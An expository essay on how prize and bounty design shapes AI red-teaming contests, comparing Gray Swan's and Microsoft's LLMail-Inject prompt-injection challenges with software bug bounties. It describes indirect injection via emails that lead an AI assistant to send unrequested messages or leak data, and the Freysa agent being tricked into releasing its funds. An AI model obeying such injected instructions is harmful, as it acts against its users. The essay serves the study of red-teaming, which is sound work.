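Finding breaks early greatly increased a competitor's winnings. The highest earner in the top ten, competing as Clovis Mint, finished fourth with 924 breaks and received $9,262. Strigiformes finished fifth with the same number of breaks and received $3,659. The overall leaderboard accounts for only $250 of the difference, and the over-refusal and newcomer prizes for at most another $600. The rest, at least $4,700, must have come from the wave leaderboards, the bounties and the shared pot, all of which favoured early breaks. The tenth-place competitor also earned more than Strigiformes, with only 835 breaks.

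Speed may not have been worth this much to the sponsors. A developer who studies the attacks after the contest closes learns about as much from a late break as from an early one. But speed is some evidence of skill, and Gray Swan and the UK institute were also recruiting.

### LLMail-Inject, where harder targets scored more

Microsoft and its partners offered a much smaller pool for LLMail-Inject, their contest on indirect prompt injection, and split it among far fewer people. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the top four teams would receive $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, so 40 percent of the money would go to first place.

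Contestants played an attacker who could send one email to a person with an AI email assistant. They had to make the assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe four levels:

- On level 1, the assistant summarised two emails, one of which was the attacker's.
- On level 2, it summarised ten, with the attacker's in the middle.
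- On level 3, it searched the inbox for a topic, so the attacker's email had to look relevant enough for the search to find it.
- On level 4, the attacker also had to steal a profit forecast from another email.

The organisers combined four levels, two models (Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and five defences to make 40 targets. Spotlighting marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey anything in them. Prompt Shield is a classifier trained to recognise injections. The LLM judge is another language model that checks for attacks. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to detect whether the model has drifted from its task. The fifth defence combines the other four.

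Contestants knew which defence they faced but couldn't see the assistant's reply. The website showed them only which steps of the attack had worked. An attack that got past the defence and made the assistant send a message to the wrong address did not count as a solution. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, roughly 180,000 went undetected, 7,200 of those made the assistant use its email tool, and 3,000 got every detail right.

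Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a target, and for solving one that few other teams solved. The bonuses therefore reflected teams' results, and the organisers didn't have to guess in advance which targets were hard. The four levels would have been a poor basis for guessing, because teams that eventually succeeded generally needed the most tries on Level 1, which was meant to be the easiest.

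| Level | Average tries before success, Prompt Shield | TaskTracker | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| 2 | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| 3 | 46 | 86 | 518 |
| 4 | 55 | 165 | 535 |

Practice explains some of this, since teams learned on one level and carried their methods to the next. Teams also differed enormously, which the averages don't show. But practice can't explain all of it. Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated the share of teams attempting a target that ever solved it, and failed tries before a success don't lower that share. On GPT-4o-mini, it was also lowest on level 1.

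The defence was a better indicator of difficulty. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent of the teams that tried to beat Prompt Shield succeeded, compared with 32 percent for the LLM judge and 17 percent for all the defences combined.

When a target's price is set afterwards by how many teams solved it, a high price may mean that the target was hard or just that few teams tried it. The researchers allowed for this in their analysis by dividing by the number of teams that tried the target, but the scoring counted only the teams that solved it. Contestants also couldn't be sure what a solution would be worth, because its value depended on how many others found one later. A live count of solutions for each target gave them some idea.

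The hard targets didn't necessarily separate the teams by much, either. Winning teams noticed that attacks that beat the strongest defence also worked on other targets, so a team that solved a hard target could solve many easier ones with little extra work. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* reports that the top two teams both solved 36 of the 40 targets and the next two both solved 35. The bonuses for speed and rarity therefore decided which of the top two teams received $4,000 and which received $3,000.

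Everyone else received nothing. The researchers count 292 teams in the main phase, while Microsoft's announcement gives 224. A specialist who beat only the hardest target would have had little chance of a prize, although the developer might have valued that one attack more than 30 easy ones. Gray Swan's contest had a similar gap between an attack's prize and its possible value to the developer, since a single break on the most robust model earned at most a few dollars from the shared pot.

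Microsoft reserved the right to extend the contest if targets proved too hard, specifically if at least a tenth of them still had fewer than four successful teams on January 20, 2025. The main phase began on December 9, 2024, and ran until February 3, so presumably that condition was met.

### Blocking the old attacks

LLMail-Inject had the same weakness as the 2025 agent contest, in that a team gained nothing from solving a target a second time by another method. The organisers addressed this in a second phase, from March 13 to April 17, 2025. They built a blocklist of successful attacks from the main phase, including paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find attacks it didn't cover to win again.

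The second phase had 24 targets, built from the first two levels, and $6,000 for the top three teams. The organisers also improved the defences, using a newer version of Prompt Shield, newer models for TaskTracker and better instructions for the LLM judge. They removed special formatting symbols that attackers had used to imitate the start of a new message.

In the main phase, 3,018 of 370,724 submissions (0.8 percent) succeeded, compared with 306 of 90,916 (0.3 percent) in the second phase. No attack in the second phase got past the combined defences with GPT-4o-mini, though some teams had managed it in the main phase. The blocklist and the better defences were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated in these results.

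In Microsoft's contest, the prize money per successful submission rose from $3.31 in the main phase to $19.61 in the second. The first figure is close to the $2.77 per break in Gray Swan's contest, but the two aren't strictly comparable because Gray Swan credited each person with only one break per pairing, while Microsoft counted every submission that worked.

A blocklist of earlier attacks is an easy way to reward new methods, because nobody has to judge whether each attack is original before paying for it. It works only if the organisers can run a second round, and a reworded attack that the blocklist misses still earns full credit.

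Both phases of LLMail-Inject required more of contestants than some earlier competitions. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, contestants in HackAPrompt, a competition published in 2023, had to make a model abandon its original task and produce a set phrase. A successful LLMail-Inject attack had to reach the model, avoid detection and make the model use a tool correctly.

### The $300,000 contest of 2026

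Gray Swan launched Indirect Prompt Injection Black on October 20, 2026, with about 75 percent more prize money than the 2025 challenge. The new contest kept the weekly waves but ran for less time.

Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, entered its own model, Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) describes the contest as a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and coordinates its use of tools. The 2026 targets were closer to the products that customers use than those in the 2025 challenge, where contestants attacked agents with simulated tools.

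Reflection's own tests suggest that the harness can matter as much as the model. The company ran one fixed injection attack against 11 models in its harness, Mirror, and repeated the test with a short policy telling the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs. On one set of tasks, the policy reduced the attack success rate, counted per attacked task, from 43.4 percent to 1.1 percent for the model Inkling 1T, and from 3.1 percent to 0.3 percent for Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the policy. Contestants can look for attacks that get around this kind of protection.

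Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that configuring the test environments and setting up attacks also takes far more technical expertise now than fooling a chatbot did. The greater demand on contestants is a reason to offer more money. A person must operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

The October contest was an addition to Gray Swan's regular series of indirect prompt injection contests, which were held in late 2025 and early 2026, and again in April, June, July and August 2026. It stood out for the size of its prize pool and the realism of its targets.

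Neither Kahn's article nor Reflection's report gives the payout rules or any results. Without the rules, readers can infer little from the size of the pool about what contestants had reason to look for. Gray Swan could spend $300,000 on 100 serious flaws at $3,000 each or on 100,000 breaks at $3 each.

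## Does a larger prize find more flaws, or different ones?

A larger prize might bring in more flaws of the kind people were already finding, or flaws that nobody thought worth looking for when the prize was smaller. The best evidence comes from bug bounties for ordinary software, which companies have run for years, keeping records of what they paid. In July 2024 Google, which runs one of the largest bounty programs, sharply raised its rewards after leaving them largely unchanged since 2013.

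### Google's 2024 increase

Google publishes maximum rewards that depend on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. In July 2024, it raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for the least important products almost unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December 2024. All six researchers have Google affiliations, and they worked from internal records. They counted 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 people, after removing duplicates and reports from research grants or special events.

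Google received an average of 35.4 flaws a month before it raised its payments and 48.3 after, a rise of 37 percent. The average payment per flaw rose much more, by 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price, which here is 37 divided by 177, or about 0.21. At that elasticity, Google would get roughly 20 percent more flaws if it doubled what it pays.

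At those averages, Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, and it received 13 more flaws a month. Each additional flaw therefore cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment, because Google also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway.

The pattern was different for the most valuable flaws, those in Google's Tier 0, which covers the domains where a flaw would have global impact. Researchers found one Tier 0 flaw every three months before Google raised its payments and more than three a month afterwards. The average payment for these flaws rose by 124 percent, to $16,626, which gives an elasticity of 7.2. Each additional Tier 0 flaw cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the average payment, because Google paid the higher rate for few flaws that it would have received anyway.

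The elasticity estimate of 7.2 is based on few Tier 0 flaws. The monthly averages work out to six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. The response was probably large, but the estimate is too imprecise to plan a budget around. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table that July, so part of the increase could come from sorting flaws differently.

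Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month, again with an elasticity above 1. But the elasticity was only about a quarter for flaws of high or critical severity, a rating based on what an attacker could do with the flaw, and their share of the total rose too little to rule out chance. So researchers seem to have moved to more important, higher-tier products and sent in more excellent reports, but it is less clear that they found worse flaws in those products.

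Some of the extra attention to important products came from Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications. Its share of all flaws fell by about half, even though its top reward more than doubled, to $75,000. The share of flaws in the least important products did not fall, so people who had been finding minor flaws apparently kept finding them.

### How far the reward explains the change

Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and for a change in the trend from that month. Both tests showed increases for all flaws together, but the increases were statistically significant at the usual threshold only for Tier 0 flaws. A delayed effect could explain the weaker overall result, because a flaw can take months to find and six months of data might not capture a slow response.

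Google launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, which makes the overall count harder to interpret. The new programme had similar rewards, but its launch may have attracted attention. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud flaws, which had made up about 40 percent of the total before the split, the increase in the overall count disappeared. The increases in Tier 0 flaws and in exceptionally good reports remained. The Google data are therefore better evidence that a larger prize finds different flaws than that it finds more of them.

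Wang and colleagues calculated the elasticities from the average amount paid, which rises when Google raises its rewards but also when researchers send in better flaws. Two other Google bounties, for abuse of its services and for open-source software, kept similar posted rewards throughout, yet their average payment rose by 76 percent and the number of flaws they received rose by 11 percent. Some of the 177 percent rise in the main programme's average payment probably has a similar cause. If so, researchers responded to a smaller price change than the calculation assumes, and the true elasticity is somewhat higher.

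It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Total finds kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 flaws and exceptionally good reports tapered off later that year. Researchers may have already found the flaws that the higher reward made worth looking for. But by then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools for finding bugs had spread, so the later figures can't be attributed to Google's rewards.

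### More people, more hours or harder targets

A larger reward raises the expected payoff in the entry condition, which can bring in more people, persuade each person to put in more hours, or draw people towards harder targets. Organisers would like to know which effect they are paying for, because each is useful in a different situation. More people help when nobody knows which approach will work, and more hours help when the work is slow. An organiser who wants to test one well-defended system mainly needs people to switch to it.

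In Google's case, the number of newcomers submitting a first report each month did not rise noticeably. Most newcomers never find a valid flaw, so more of them would have made little difference. The higher reward seems to have attracted a small group of very productive people. Newcomers found a larger share of all flaws in the second half of 2024 than in either the first half of that year or the second half of 2023. Only a handful of researchers moved over from Google's other bounties.

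Veterans, meaning anyone who had sent in a report before the increase, found fewer flaws in total after it. This is normal, because some people leave in any six-month period. But veterans found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more of the exceptionally good reports, which suggests that they moved their effort to targets that now paid better. So the overall count rose largely because of newcomers, though both groups contributed to the rise in high-value flaws.

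Google's records contain reports but not hours worked, so the study can't determine whether a veteran who found one Tier 0 flaw instead of three ordinary ones switched targets, worked longer, or both.

The Covid pandemic is a rare case in which more people joined bug bounties while the rewards stayed the same. CEPR, a network of economists, published a summary of research by Zrahia and co-authors on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bug bounties for other organisations. They compared March to May 2020 with the same months in the surrounding years. In terms of the entry condition, lockdowns and layoffs reduced what people could earn elsewhere. Many more researchers joined, and the number of valid reports rose greatly.

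Most of that increase came from duplicates. Bugcrowd's clients pay only the first person to report a flaw, and the chance of being paid for a valid report fell from just over one in three in 2019 to one in six in 2020, before recovering in 2021. The number of programmes had grown only a little, so a much larger crowd was searching much the same software. Zrahia and co-authors estimate that the number of paid reports would have more than doubled if companies had opened enough new targets to keep the usual share of reports paid.

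Duplicate reports are easy to see in a bug bounty because nobody gets paid for them. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest credited each person separately for breaking the same scenario on the same model, so newcomers repeating each other's attacks would have raised the number of breaks. An organiser who spent more on publicity could mistake that increase for a more productive contest.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, are more optimistic about crowds. They studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, another company that hosts such programmes, and found that the number of rewarded discoveries rose faster than the number of researchers enrolled. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. They explain that each person finds the flaws that suit their particular skills and habits, and leaves others for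 people with different ones. This is reasonable, but the comparison is between programmes, and software with many flaws will attract many researchers, which may explain part of the relationship.

Maillart and colleagues also found that higher payments did not keep people searching. The chance of finding a flaw falls by about a quarter each time a programme's age doubles. Researchers earn more on average for later discoveries, but not enough to make up for the extra difficulty, so they move to newly opened programmes.

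### A low response on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used a larger HackerOne dataset of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne. They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme received each month varied with the size of its bounties, controlling for the programme's age, how quickly it dealt with reports and, in some versions, all differences between programmes that stayed constant over time.

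A typical HackerOne programme paid $367 per flaw and received four valid reports a month. The estimates suggest that doubling the bounty would add about half a report a month. That gives an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the overall figure for Google, even though HackerOne's clients are mostly much smaller and pay much less.

Sridhar and Ng take this to mean that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience, reputation or wanting to help. They see it as good news for small companies that can't afford large rewards. Another explanation is that researchers do care about money but have already found most of the flaws they can find easily. Wang and colleagues suggest something like this for the low-value flaws at Google. A larger prize would be wasted on researchers who are indifferent to pay, but it might still work for hard flaws if researchers have only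 run out of easy ones.

The HackerOne estimate can't show whether larger prizes find more flaws or different ones, because the data did not include the severity of each flaw. A month in which researchers find one serious flaw will show a high payment and few reports, while a month of trivial finds will show the opposite. This makes money look less effective than it is, and Sridhar and Ng say they probably underestimated the elasticity. They also adjusted statistically for reverse causation in how fast companies handled reports and in the number of new programmes, but not in the bounty itself.

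Reverse causation is plausible. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*, Google justified its 2024 reward increase by saying that its products had become more secure and their flaws harder to find. Companies that raise rewards for this reason will tend to pay the most when flaws are scarcest, which can make a high reward look ineffective.

HackerOne managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers, who want exposure, hardly respond to price, while the best researchers, who have many other options, respond more. This was only the managers' impression, but it is consistent with the arrival of the few very productive people at Google after the increase.

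### Two AI contests at $86 a head

AI contests have produced nothing comparable to the Google study. Dividing the prize money by the results gives figures that look interesting at first for two of Gray Swan's contests.

| | Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Indirect prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | About 465 |
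| Attempts per participant | About 900 | About 585 |
| Breaks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per break | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The larger contest had 4.3 times the money and 4.3 times the people, but two contests aren't enough to show how the number of entrants depends on the prize. If it grows in proportion, at one contestant per $86, the $300,000 contest of October 2026 should have drawn about 3,500 people. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, the maximum number of entrants grows with the square root of the prize, so 4.3 times the money should attract only about twice as many people. The two rules would have seemed equally plausible in advance, and it's possible that neither is right.

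The two contests differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of prize size on participation. The agent challenge allowed direct attacks as well as indirect ones, and its newcomer prizes and job interviews gave people extra reasons to enter. The later contest used other models and scenarios and had a stricter test for what counted as a break. Any of these differences could have changed how many people entered or how long they stayed. Sponsors may also put more money into a contest that they already expect to be popular, so a larger prize could be a result of expected turnout rather than a cause of it.

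The difference in cost per break is also hard to interpret. Contestants in the later contest made fewer attempts each, and about 3 percent of attempts succeeded in both contests. With equal prize money per contestant, fewer attempts each meant a higher cost per break. Contestants might have made fewer attempts because the scenarios were harder and took longer to attack, because the contest was shorter, or because they were less keen.

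Even with identical targets, cost per break would be a poor guide to value. An organiser could halve it by adding a few old, weak models that everyone can break, and the sponsors would learn nothing from the extra breaks. Sixty people using one method would also count as 60 results. By this measure, the second phase of Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest was six times worse value than the first, even though contestants had to find something new in the second phase.

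The figures above also cover only prize money, not the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and reviewing the appeals. A better measure for a sponsor would be the full cost divided by the number of methods it didn't already know about, though this would require counting those methods.

None of the AI contests described so far has measured any of the three effects of a bigger prize. Their organisers count people and attempts and can see which models contestants chose to attack, but they have no comparison with what similar contestants would have done on the same targets for different money. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew heavy traffic in the agent challenge, which paid nothing extra for hard models. If the contest had offered such prizes, a researcher might easily have attributed the same traffic to them.

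An organiser could measure fairly cheaply whether a larger bounty draws attempts from one target to another. In the agent challenge, Gray Swan could have doubled its $300 first-break bounty for half the models, chosen at random each week, and compared the attempts on the two halves. Measuring whether more money brings in more people would take longer, because the organiser would have to vary the whole pool from one contest to the next while keeping the rules the same. Gray Swan's regular series on indirect prompt injection might allow this if the company were willing to set some pools at random.

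### OpenAI's $172,000 bounty

OpenAI raised its security rewards on November 2, 2026, and most headlines gave a top figure of about $172,000. The base reward for an exceptional flaw did not change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) puts it at up to $100,000, the level OpenAI set in March 2025, when it raised its top reward from $20,000.

The rest comes from bonuses that are multiplied together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for researchers in the top tier of a new loyalty scheme. The total in OpenAI's example is $171,925, which implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the example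 is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid anyone that amount.

The larger change is further down the scale, where the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. Google's experience suggests that with a broad increase like this, OpenAI will spend a good deal on flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. The bonuses are better targeted because they reward people for examining new features and for showing engineers exactly how a flaw works.

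OpenAI is applying the new rates to reports it has already received but not yet rewarded, and topping up bounties from the previous 30 days. The extra money may keep researchers loyal, but it can't have caused them to find those flaws.

The advertised maximum is also a poor guide to what researchers can expect to earn. Before the increase, according to Punto Informatico, the security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. Google paid an average of $16,626 for Tier 0 flaws in the second half of 2024, when the maximum was $101,010. If researchers judge a bounty by what their colleagues receive, a company could raise the maximum without changing researchers' behavior much.

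The $172,000 also appears to be for software flaws, not jailbreaks. The press reports describe a security programme, and OpenAI's examples involve reading other people's messages or taking over their accounts. OpenAI pays for at least one kind of jailbreak separately, through its Bio Bug Bounty. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that the top reward there is for a universal jailbreak of the model's biological safeguards, and that partial results may earn smaller sums. Researchers have to apply, meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement before starting. Someone who is good at jailbreaking models but has no experience attacking software therefore has little to gain from the November increase.

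## What happens when prizes grow or targets arrive over time?

An organiser who doesn't know how hard a flaw is to find can start with a small reward and raise it until somebody claims it. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed this for ordinary software while he was at Harvard. Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, describes a market in which testers compete to report defects, and the price they accept serves as a measure of the product's quality. As Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, explains it, the scheme works like this:

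1. Before releasing a product, the developer gives copies to testers and offers a small reward for any flaw.
2. The reward grows steadily until someone reports a flaw.
3. A trusted third party checks the report, which must include a program that exploits the flaw, and pays the tester. Only the first person to report a particular flaw earns anything.
4. The reward drops back to its starting value and begins to climb again, while the developer fixes the flaw.

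A minor flaw earns only a fraction of the current reward, but it still resets the price. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and stands at $436 after 14 days without a report. (He gives the rate as $1 a day, but his sums use $1 an hour.)

A rising reward appeals to the developer because it doesn't need to know what finding a flaw costs. Suppose three testers would need at least $300, $500 and $900 to start searching. A developer who wants to be sure of attracting one of them might offer a fixed $900. If the reward rises instead, the cheapest tester can start once it passes $300, and she has to report before it gets much beyond $500, when the second tester has reason to join in. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) relies on this threat from the next-cheapest tester to keep the price down.

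The total bill is also fairly predictable. Because the reward restarts after each claim, the periods of growth add up to no more than the length of the test. Ozment's budget is therefore

rt + vR₀

where r is the rate of growth, t the length of the test, v the number of flaws and R₀ the starting reward. At $24 a day from a base of $100, ten flaws over 60 days would cost at most $2,440. The formula implies that a tester who holds out for a higher price costs the developer little extra money, because whoever reports next starts from the base again. The developer loses time instead.

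A low starting reward may attract too few testers, because they have to learn how a product works before they can find flaws. Ozment suggests making the first few rewards large, since testers who know the product can search for further flaws with less effort. He also allows for sudden jumps in the reward. Anthropic made such a jump when it announced prizes for a public test that had already opened.

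### Waiting for a higher price

A growing prize may tempt someone who has found a flaw to delay reporting it. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and grows by 10 percent a week. If she waits a week, she can claim $1,100, but she gets nothing if a rival reports the same flaw first. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth (1 − q) × $1,100 on average, which is more than $1,000 only if q is below about 9 percent. For any weekly growth rate g, the limit on q is g/(1 + g).

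Ten rivals can be enough to reach that limit. If each has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw in a given week, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6 percent, and she should claim the reward now.

She has another reason to hurry, because a report of a different flaw also resets the reward to its base. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone reports her flaw and a 5 percent chance that someone reports another, in which case she would settle for the base reward of $100. Waiting is then worth $995 on average, slightly less than the $1,000 she could claim now. She could keep waiting after a reset, but at 10 percent growth a week, the reward would take about 24 weeks to return to $1,000.

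The organiser can also discourage waiting by raising the reward by a fixed dollar amount. An increase of $24 a day adds 24 percent to a $100 reward, but only 2.4 percent to a $1,000 reward. At $1,000, a daily chance of just over 2 percent that someone else claims the reward first is enough to make waiting a mistake. If the reward grows by a fixed percentage instead, the incentive to wait stays the same as the reward rises.

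This depends on testers finding the same flaws. Ozment assumes that some flaws are easier to find than others, so testers will tend to discover the easy ones independently. He acknowledges a challenge from Eric Rescorla, a security researcher who modelled flaws as randomly distributed. If Rescorla is right, a tester has little reason to fear rivals, and an increasing reward may not be useful. The many duplicate reports on Bugcrowd support Ozment's assumption.

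But duplicates are probably most common among easy flaws. Someone with an unusual method is less likely to have another tester report the same flaw first and can wait longer, so the developer may hear about the most interesting flaws last. Ozment expects this too, at least for testers with high-value flaws.

A prize for breaking one particular AI model creates more pressure to claim early, because any successful attack can win it. Even if a contestant is right that nobody else will think of her attack, a rival may win first with a cruder one.

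Contestants could also agree to hold out together for a larger reward. Ozment's main defence is to keep the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone, and he warns that an official forum would make collusion easier. AI contests tend to have such forums. Croft, in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, recalls contestants in Gray Swan's 2024 championship swapping tips on its Discord server. That contest paid for first breaks, so contestants had good reason not to wait. Adding a rising reward to a community like this would give its members a reason to agree to wait.

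Testers also have to trust the organiser. A developer who no longer wanted to pay a large reward could have an accomplice report a flaw the developer already knew about, which would reset the reward. Ozment recommends having a third party hold the prize money. He also thinks most cheating would be discouraged because the fake report would make the product look less secure.

Ozment compares the scheme to a Dutch auction in reverse, because the price rises until a seller accepts it instead of falling until a buyer does. He prefers this to collecting sealed bids at intervals because a rising reward is always open to testers, whereas a tester who has to wait for the next round of bidding might sell the flaw to criminals.

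### Pots that the contestants fill

Contestants supplied much of the money for the growing prizes in two AI contests. Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to hand it over. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78 percent with each further message, up to $4,500. The organisers put 70 percent of the fees into the pot. On the 482nd attempt, one of the 195 players won $47,316 by convincing the agent that its function for paying out money was for receiving it.

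The fee rule implies total fees of about $53,000, 70 percent of which is only $37,000. The rest of the prize may have come from money in the pot at the start, or from a rise in the price of ether, the cryptocurrency players paid in.

The growing pot made an attempt less attractive than it looked, because the fee grew too. After 100 attempts, a message cost about $22 and the pot contained about $1,050 in fees, so a player needed a 2.1 percent chance of success to break even. After 480 attempts, the pot from fees was about 35 times larger, but the break-even chance had fallen only to 1.1 percent. It would have stayed at that level until the fee reached its cap after nearly 800 attempts. The pot also held some money that didn't come from fees, so the actual break-even chance was slightly lower. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* gives the price of the final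 message as $449.22, or just under 1 percent of the prize.

A player with a working attack might have gained by waiting. Near the end, each failed message added a little over $300 to the pot, about 0.7 percent of its value. Letting someone else send the next message was worthwhile if that message had less than a 0.7 percent chance of winning, and after hundreds of failures in a row the chance was probably lower. But the player would have been relying on other players to keep spending more than $400 a message. It is not known whether the winner waited.

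Stormrae ran King Arthur on the same 70 percent rule. According to the company's press release, the contest paid out a little over $28,000, less than Freysa, but had about 75 times as many participants. If the winners took the whole pot and players had funded all of it, players spent about $40,000, or roughly 60 cents a prompt. Freysa's fee rule implies an average of about $110 a message. The low price of an attempt therefore seems to explain King Arthur's turnout better than the prize does, though Stormrae may also have been better at publicity.

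The price of an attempt affects how people search. Freysa's players sent an average of 2.5 messages each, and King Arthur's players sent 4.3. Entrants in the 2025 agent challenge, who didn't pay to attack, made about 900 attempts each. Someone who pays more than $100 for a message will think carefully before sending it but can't learn much by trial and error.

When players are the only source of money, they must lose as a group, getting back at most 70 cents of every dollar they spend. A skilled attacker can still profit from everyone else's failures, and many people presumably play for fun, but the entry condition suggests that well-informed contestants of average ability should stay away. An outside sponsor can avoid this by adding its own money.

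Freysa's game ended with the first success, so its $47,000 prize produced only one break. Schechter's scheme keeps producing reports because the developer fixes each flaw and the reward then restarts. Fixing flaws is harder with an AI model, because a fix for one attack may not stop a reworded version. If the reward restarts too soon, the last winner can claim it again with much the same method. The blocklist that Microsoft used in the second phase of LLMail-Inject would help, but it would lead to arguments about which paraphrases it covers.

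### New targets every week

Waves usually encourage contestants to hurry. When the first person to break a target earns a bounty, a contestant who already has a working attack can only lose by waiting. Gray Swan's shared pots created milder pressure to hurry, because breaks earned nothing once a pot was full.

Croft describes the experience of the 2024 championship, which offered prizes for first breaks during its opening sprint. Contestants raced to break as many of the 25 models as they could, often on subjects they had never tried. The rules allowed only one message per attack. A race like this gives the organiser results quickly, but it favours methods that contestants already know, because anyone who stops to develop a new one will lose bounties to others.

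A new wave of targets restarts the competition, but earlier entrants have some advantage. Contestants in the 2025 agent challenge kept what they had learned, so someone who joined in the third week faced rivals with two weeks' more practice.

Whether contestants hold attacks back for a later wave depends on what happens to an attack after they use it. If the models stay the same and nobody else can see the attack, using it now doesn't stop a contestant from using it again on next week's scenarios. The 2025 rules required contestants to keep their attacks private, so they had little reason to save any. In LLMail-Inject, a team with two good methods might have used one and saved the other if it had known in advance that a second phase would block successful attacks from the first.

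If a reward rises until a known end date, a tester who doesn't fear rivals will wait until the last day to report a flaw. The developer may then receive many reports at once, with no time left to fix anything. Weekly waves spread the work out because each has its own prizes and deadline.

Organisers don't always keep to the schedule. The 2024 championship was meant to last 24 hours, but nobody broke Gray Swan's own three Cygnet models in that time, and Croft says the company extended the contest to a month in the hope that someone would. More time lets contestants develop attacks for the hardest targets. It also changes who is likely to win, since someone who can spare a day may not be able to spare a month. Microsoft handled extensions better in LLMail-Inject by publishing the conditions for one beforehand.

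### Models that join late

Adding a model partway through a contest can make it look weaker than it is. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, after contestants had spent weeks refining their attacks on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two models are equally robust, and rough early versions of an attack succeed against each model 1 percent of the time, while refined versions succeed 20 percent of the time. Contestants make 900 rough attempts and 100 refined ones against the model available from the start, and break it 29 times, a rate of 2.9 percent. They make only the 100 refined attempts against the model added later, so its rate is 20 percent.

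The same contest provides good evidence that refined attacks also work on models that weren't in it. The researchers tried their selected attacks on two such models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most of the models they tested, including these two, broke the rules in nearly every scenario.

A target's late arrival may also distort what researchers conclude about the attacks. Attacks that succeeded on o3 transferred to other models unusually well. The researchers generally take good transfer as a sign that an attack was strong enough to beat a robust model. But contestants may have reused methods on o3 that had already worked on other models, and those attacks would transfer well however robust o3 was.

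Organisers can compare models more fairly by using only scenarios released after every model had joined. Contestants then have equal experience when they attack each model, though they may still know the older models better. Replaying one fixed set of attacks against all the models also removes the difference in timing, but it has the weaknesses of a benchmark.

For some purposes, the late model's higher rate is the more useful figure. When a company releases a model, real attackers try what worked on the previous one, so a developer who wants to know how its model will fare in its first week should want contestants to arrive with their methods ready.

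### Before or after release

Ozment thought the case for a rising reward was strongest before release, when waiting delays the product but exposes no customers. In his scheme, the developer releases the product once the reward has gone unclaimed for some time, then offers a second reward for security flaws alone. The second reward starts higher than the first and can rise or stay fixed.

Offering rewards after release creates other problems. Customers use software in ways that testers never tried, so a developer may suddenly have to pay for many more flaws. A tester could also report a flaw, collect the reward and sell the details to criminals before the developer fixes it. Ozment proposes withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before the fix is ready, but admits this works only if the withheld sum is more than criminals would pay.

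AI developers already use contests to test models before release. The 2025 challenge included several unreleased models under code names, which let developers test them without announcing them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the October 2026 contest among the outside tests of Beam before deployment. Testing before release is especially important for an open-weight model like Beam, because Reflection can publish a corrected version but can't make people stop using the old one.

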